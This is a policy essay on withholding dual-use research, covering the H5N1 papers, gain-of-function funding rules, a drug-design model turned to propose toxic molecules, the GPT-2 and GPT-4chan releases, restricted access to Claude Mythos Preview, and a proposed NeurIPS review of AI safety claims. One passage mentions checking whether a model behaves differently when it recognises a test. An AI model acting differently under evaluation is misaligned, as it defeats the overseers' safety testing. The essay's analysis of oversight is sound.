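| Late 2011 | Biosecurity board, unanimously | Publish both papers without the methods and mutations | No |
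| January 2012 | Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers | Pause such experiments for 60 days | No |
| February 2012 | Meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) | Prefer full publication, after a delay | No |
| March 2012 | Biosecurity board, unanimously | Publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full | No |
| March 2012 | Biosecurity board, 12 votes to 6 | Publish Fouchier's revised paper after some clarifications | No |
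| April 2012 | US health secretary | Agree with the board's new advice | No |
| April 2012 | Dutch government | Grant Fouchier an export licence for the paper | Yes |

Dutch officials treated the manuscript as sensitive technology that needed an export licence, which Fouchier applied for under protest. The researchers extended their 60-day pause, which lasted until January 2013.

Before the board voted again, both authors revised their papers, and the board heard more from flu specialists and saw security information. Most members now thought the papers would help officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses and did not seem to enable direct misuse. The six who voted against Fouchier's paper thought it would help someone misuse the research in the near future. They also doubted that health officials could benefit soon, because wild viruses might evolve differently and existing monitoring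 was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, in a special issue that the blog emptywheel noted was free to read. The blog called the board's fears "entirely unfounded", but a third of the voting members still thought Fouchier's paper dangerous, and its publication did not prove them wrong.

### Why leaving out the methods failed

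The authors and editors did hold the papers back for months, so the board's lack of legal power does not explain the failure. The harder problem was getting the missing details to the people who needed them. Public laboratories in countries where H5N1 was circulating could have used the list of mutations to check their samples. Someone would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, send them the details securely and prevent leaks. The US government started work on such a system, but the WHO meeting concluded that nobody could set one up quickly enough, partly because countries' laws differed.

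Participants at the meeting also said that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the authors had removed, since the methods were not new. If so, redaction would have hindered an ordinary public laboratory more than a skilled attacker. Wang and Kosinski's refusal to name the dating site they used had a similar effect. Some of the 22 participants were directly involved in the research, so the group was not neutral, but the biosecurity board made much the same point about sharing in March. It urged the government to build a system for sharing sensitive findings with selected researchers, because it expected to need one for later papers.

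The board also worried that the United States would seem to be keeping useful health information from its partners. Flu monitoring depends on countries sending virus samples abroad, and the WHO had only recently negotiated an agreement on sharing samples and the benefits of research on them.

By then the experiments were over and the viruses were in freezers. The board said that people should identify such research well before a manuscript is ready to publish.

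### Deciding before the experiment

The US government has since shifted its control of hazardous biology from publication to funding. It issued policies in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, but enforced them unevenly. According to Reason (2025), the federal panel meant to vet the riskiest experiments after 2017 reviewed only a handful and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. In May 2025 the White House paused funding for "gain-of-function" research, which makes viruses and other agents more dangerous, until it had a stricter policy (Axios, *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research*, 2025).

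The US government released the new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that July. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or infect new species. The ban would probably cover a proposal like Fouchier's.

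For less clear-cut proposals, the process has several steps:

- The lead scientist states in writing whether the project could produce one of the seven outcomes.
- If it could, a committee at the scientist's institution helps to weigh the risks and benefits and to write a plan for avoiding the prohibited research.
- A single national review body examines the proposal, normally within 90 days, and sends the funding agency a recommendation.
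- The agency decides. The review body can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists said there was no risk.

Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. Reviewers must also consider how others could misuse the results, whereas under the federal rules on human subjects, institutional review boards (IRBs) should not weigh such long-range effects.

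The ban applies only to federally funded research. Institutions that receive federal money must report privately funded work of this kind, but the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop that work. Journals receive only advice that editors "could consider" reviewing risky manuscripts more strictly, so editors have about as much discretion as they had in 2011.

Microbiologists object that the ban is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer laboratories and training instead of prohibiting work that helps to prevent disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The objection has some force, because participants at the WHO meeting thought the 2011 experiments were useful for public health. CIDRAP reported that the government planned to put the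 policy into effect in mid-November. The earlier suspension continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. NIH told grant holders in July that it was working on implementation (*USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including machine learning, even if the software designs new biological agents. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make such an agent in a laboratory, or if the research involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern.

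### A drug-design program and toxic molecules

Four scientists had shown in 2022 why people might worry about the computational stage. Two of them, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company whose software proposes molecules that might make good drugs. The software normally penalises molecules that seem likely to be toxic. For a Swiss government conference on chemical and biological weapons, the scientists made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons absent from its training examples, and the software predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

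Urbina and colleagues described the experiment in a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They published the general idea, the number of molecules, the time it took and a chart comparing the molecules with known substances. They withheld the new molecules and important details of the method, though the journal's reviewers could see those details. They also did not release the software, which is commercial.

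In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins describes how the journals handled the commentary. *Science* rejected it. *Nature Machine Intelligence* took many months and several rounds of comments, and the journal and its reviewers asked the authors to remove much of the remaining detail. One of the two reviewers the journal later named was Carina Prunkl, who had written about the limits of broader-impact statements. The journal published the commentary early by mistake, before the authors could prepare for press questions, and made it free to read for a month to compensate. People emailed to ask for the molecules, and Ekins refused.

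Like Kosinski, the authors defended publication as a warning. Their warning needed less technical detail than his, because a chemist can understand the danger without seeing any of the new molecules. The authors returned to the subject that July in a letter to the journal, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022).

The result was also less certain than headlines about 40,000 chemical weapons suggested, because the toxicity figures were predictions. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, or checked whether a chemist could make them. Ekins regards the rediscovery of known weapons as enough validation. It is decent evidence that the software was searching in the right area, but it does not show how many of the unfamiliar molecules would be poisonous. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, thought the fear unreasonable, since the world already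 has plenty of chemical weapons. Someone who wants to poison people may well find an old weapon easier to make than an untested new one. New substances could still cause trouble for governments, because they might not be on the lists officials use to control dangerous chemicals.

The journal's caution probably did some good, but its effect was limited, as with the flu papers. Ekins says that the company used publicly available data and software, so a competent specialist might reconstruct much of what the journal removed. The new federal policy would not have stopped the experiment, even though NIH grants had supported the company's software, because the work was purely computational and the policy covers biological agents and toxins, not synthetic chemicals.

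Urbina and colleagues recommended that developers keep such models on their own computers and let others use them through an online interface, where the developer can refuse a request. Their example was OpenAI, which had put its language model GPT-3 behind a waiting list. The company had let people download and keep copies of its previous model, GPT-2.

### GPT-2, released in four stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages. The model could continue a user's opening sentence with several paragraphs of mostly coherent text. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the full model for the time being, because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam and abuse. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld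 the training data and training code.

It then released larger versions over nine months. A model's size here means its number of parameters, or weights:

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

OpenAI wanted time to study the smaller versions in use and to let others prepare. It gave some outside researchers early access to larger versions so they could test for misuse and work on detecting machine-written text. It admitted from the start that other groups could build a similar model, and hoped only to limit how many could do so at first.

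Many researchers were unimpressed, and some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. Others complained that outsiders could not check its claims without access to the model, and that secrecy favoured rich laboratories that could afford to train their own. Hugh Zhang argued in *Dear OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that people had learned to distrust photographs because everyone knew about Photoshop, and that they would learn to distrust text too if the tools were public. That awareness might protect people from fake news, but it would not reduce the amount of spam they receive.

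In August 2019 two researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model the same size as the full GPT-2. They estimated that repeating the work would cost about $50,000 in rented computing time. Three months later OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

In *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019), OpenAI reported that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no sign that they had done it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and the half-size one 6.72, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

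The lack of evidence of misuse does not show whether the delay was necessary. The full model was unavailable for most of those nine months, so little misuse would be expected whether or not the fears were justified. Misuse would also have been hard to spot, since OpenAI's detector recognised only about 95% of the full model's text, which the company said was not accurate enough to rely on alone. The Cornell comparison has a weakness that also appeared in the NeurIPS impact statements. If a release is acceptable as long as it is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, a developer can justify a long series of them.

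Even so, the staged release was an easy experiment to try. OpenAI could have stopped it if the early versions had caused serious trouble, though it could not have recalled copies people had already downloaded.

### GPT-4chan, restricted afterwards

In June 2022 the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released a language model, GPT-4chan, without any such staging. Kilcher had further trained an open model on more than three years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racism and other abuse. Kilcher then let bots running GPT-4chan post thousands of messages on the same board without telling its users, and put the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

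Hugging Face first removed the feature that let visitors try the model in a browser, then blocked downloads, but people had already made copies. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised an open letter, *Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan* (2022), which hundreds of researchers signed. They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as detecting abuse, but thought that releasing bots on a forum did not pass any test of reasonableness.

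Kilcher asked critics to point to someone the model had harmed. Most of the posts probably made little difference to a board already full of abuse. But the users had not agreed to take part, which was also the problem with the Zurich experiment on Reddit. Anyone who downloaded the model could also have used it to flood a more civil forum.

No conference had a say in the release of GPT-2 or GPT-4chan. GPT-2 was the more capable model for its time, and its developer restricted it at first and released it later. The only organisation that restricted access to GPT-4chan was a hosting company, which had no duty to review the model in advance and acted after complaints began.

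### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better than earlier models at hacking computer systems. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. The reasoning is similar to that behind the rules on disclosing security flaws, but here a product's maker gets a tool for finding flaws instead of a report of one.

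Unlike the downloadable versions of GPT-2, a model that people use through an online interface stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can watch for abuse and withdraw the model later.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed the public evidence on the danger in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but thought the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. An attacker may only need to exploit known flaws, because many organisations are slow to install fixes. If other developers stay on the old trend, their models will match Mythos at exploiting flaws in roughly seven months, so the restriction gave the selected organisations a short head start at best.

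Outsiders could not fully check Anthropic's account. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, note that Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre published their own assessments. But Anthropic had blacked out important parts of its risk assessment and relied heavily on internal tests that nobody else could repeat. Vishwarupe and colleagues nevertheless consider this the most cooperative disclosure by any developer so far.

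On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. After two months of restricting access, Anthropic had moved to filtering requests. Filtering depends on inferring a user's intent, which is difficult in security work because a defender testing a company's network and an attacker breaking into it may ask for the same thing.

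### Who could have stopped the release

No journal or conference could block the release of Mythos Preview, because Anthropic did not need to publish in one. University scientists need publications to get jobs and grants, so editors have influence over them. Anthropic makes money from access to its models, and it can put a technical report on its own website whenever it chooses. NeurIPS had no paper on the model to reject. Even if Anthropic had submitted one, review takes months, and the company went from restricted access to general release in about two months.

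The US government did have power over the release and used it that summer, as Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes. A June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement but called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

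As in the bird-flu dispute, the legally binding restriction was an export control, a type of law written mainly to keep goods and technology from reaching the wrong countries. Export controls take effect quickly and can restrict a hosted model even after its release. But they are a poor way to decide scientific questions, because officials need not publish their reasons. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still keeping details of the framework secret. Developers therefore cannot easily tell what would make a model acceptable, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted on good evidence, a changed safeguard or something unrelated to safety.

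### Three levels of disclosure for safety claims

A conference could still influence what developers say about their models. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to require better evidence for "frontier AI safety claims", which assert that a very capable model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or suitable for release. Reporting a benchmark score would not count as such a claim, but using the score to justify releasing a model would. The rule would cover models trained with more than certain amounts of computation, and any paper that tests a model for abilities such as hacking, deception or help with weapons.

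Authors would list each claim, say which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and choose one of three levels of disclosure:

| Level | When it applies | What authors provide | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not materially add to the risk | Test questions, code, scoring rules and model version, so that anyone can repeat the test | An ordinary scientific claim |
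| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | The same kind of material to a confidential panel, and a summary to the public | A strong claim with stated limits |
| Claim-restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | A public explanation of why | Background only, not a claim that a model is safe to release |

Ordinary reviewers would check the level authors chose, and the panel could order more disclosure. If authors refused, the published paper would carry a "Restricted Claim" label. NeurIPS could also reject papers whose authors asked for secrecy in bad faith.

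The controlled level is the most interesting because it addresses the problem that defeated redaction in 2012, when the flu researchers had no trusted body that could examine the details and vouch for them. A panel of five to seven people from universities, government AI safety institutes and independent testing organisations would do this. Members would have to step aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years or had recently taken money from the authors' company. They would work in a secure system, run by an institute or similar host, that allowed no local copies and logged who had opened what. They would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supports the claim.

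Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an invented paper in which researchers claim that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 test questions about weapons. The panel finds that the program grading the answers disagreed with human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200, and that the researchers did not allow for this when comparing the result with the threshold. It also finds that they tested the model without the tools that would let it act by itself, and did not check whether it behaved differently because it recognised a test. The panel still judges the claim adequately supported within its stated scope.

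The example is useful, but readers could not tell from the panel's short statement whether an 8% grading error mattered, because that depends on how close the model came to the threshold. Many would see only the label "Confidentially Reviewed" and take it for approval of the model.

The main objection from openness is that science normally lets any sceptic check a result, but with a panel the sceptic would have to trust a small group. Gokaslan and Cohen needed nobody's permission to test OpenAI's assumptions about GPT-2, and the best criticisms of the face classifiers came from people no editor had appointed. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies already withhold this evidence, so the realistic alternative to a panel is often no outside check at all. That is a good reply for truly hazardous tests, but for others the panel would give companies a respectable new way to avoid public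 scrutiny unless it regularly refused them.

The opposite objection is that material could leak from confidential review. The panel would handle collections of dangerous questions and answers, and every additional reader adds some risk. The third level is for material too sensitive even for the panel, so the most dangerous tests could never support a claim of safety in a NeurIPS paper, however well a company had carried them out.

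### Cost and unequal access

In the first year, NeurIPS would add only five questions to its checklist, and most authors would answer "no" to the first and skip the rest. The panel would start in the second year with at most five papers, at 40 to 60 hours each, or 200 to 300 hours in total. That is manageable, but the number of papers could grow quickly. If 1% of the 13,321 papers submitted in 2023 had needed the panel, reviewing them would have taken about 5,300 to 8,000 hours. For a larger workload, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose sending some papers to a single reviewer or a partner organisation and keeping the full panel for the most consequential claims. The estimate excludes the secure computers, which the host institutions would pay for.

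Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections, none about unequal access. The institutes they name as hosts are in Britain, the United States and Japan, with others emerging in the European Union and India. Researchers elsewhere would be asked to rely on a few rich or powerful countries' reviews of models that people use everywhere. The biosecurity board recognised a similar problem in 2012, when countries that supplied flu samples might have had to ask the US government for the results. Access was also unequal under Project Glasswing, because organisations that Anthropic had not selected could not use the new model to defend themselves.

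The rules could also be harder on critics than on companies. An academic who tests a commercial model for dangerous abilities would have to fill in the same inventory, but may know only the product's public name, not which version they tested or which filters were on. The company knows all of this and has lawyers to arrange a confidential review. NeurIPS could reduce the imbalance by asking outsiders only for what they can know and letting the panel request the rest from the developer, though the developer could refuse.

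The second of the five objections is that companies do not need NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit important work there because peer review makes it more credible, and that regulators give more weight to reviewed findings. This is plausible for a company that wants to persuade a regulator. The proposal would not have affected the release of Mythos Preview, and it does not aim to control releases.

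The proposal also wouldn't keep a harmful method out of print. It applies to claims about safety, so a paper that taught readers how to misuse a model but made no safety claim would still go through the ordinary ethics review. The proposal mostly addresses validity, by making it harder to call a model safe on evidence that nobody else has seen. That alone would make the first-year checklist worth having, because a regulator reading "our model is below the threshold" could at least find out which model the authors had tested and how.
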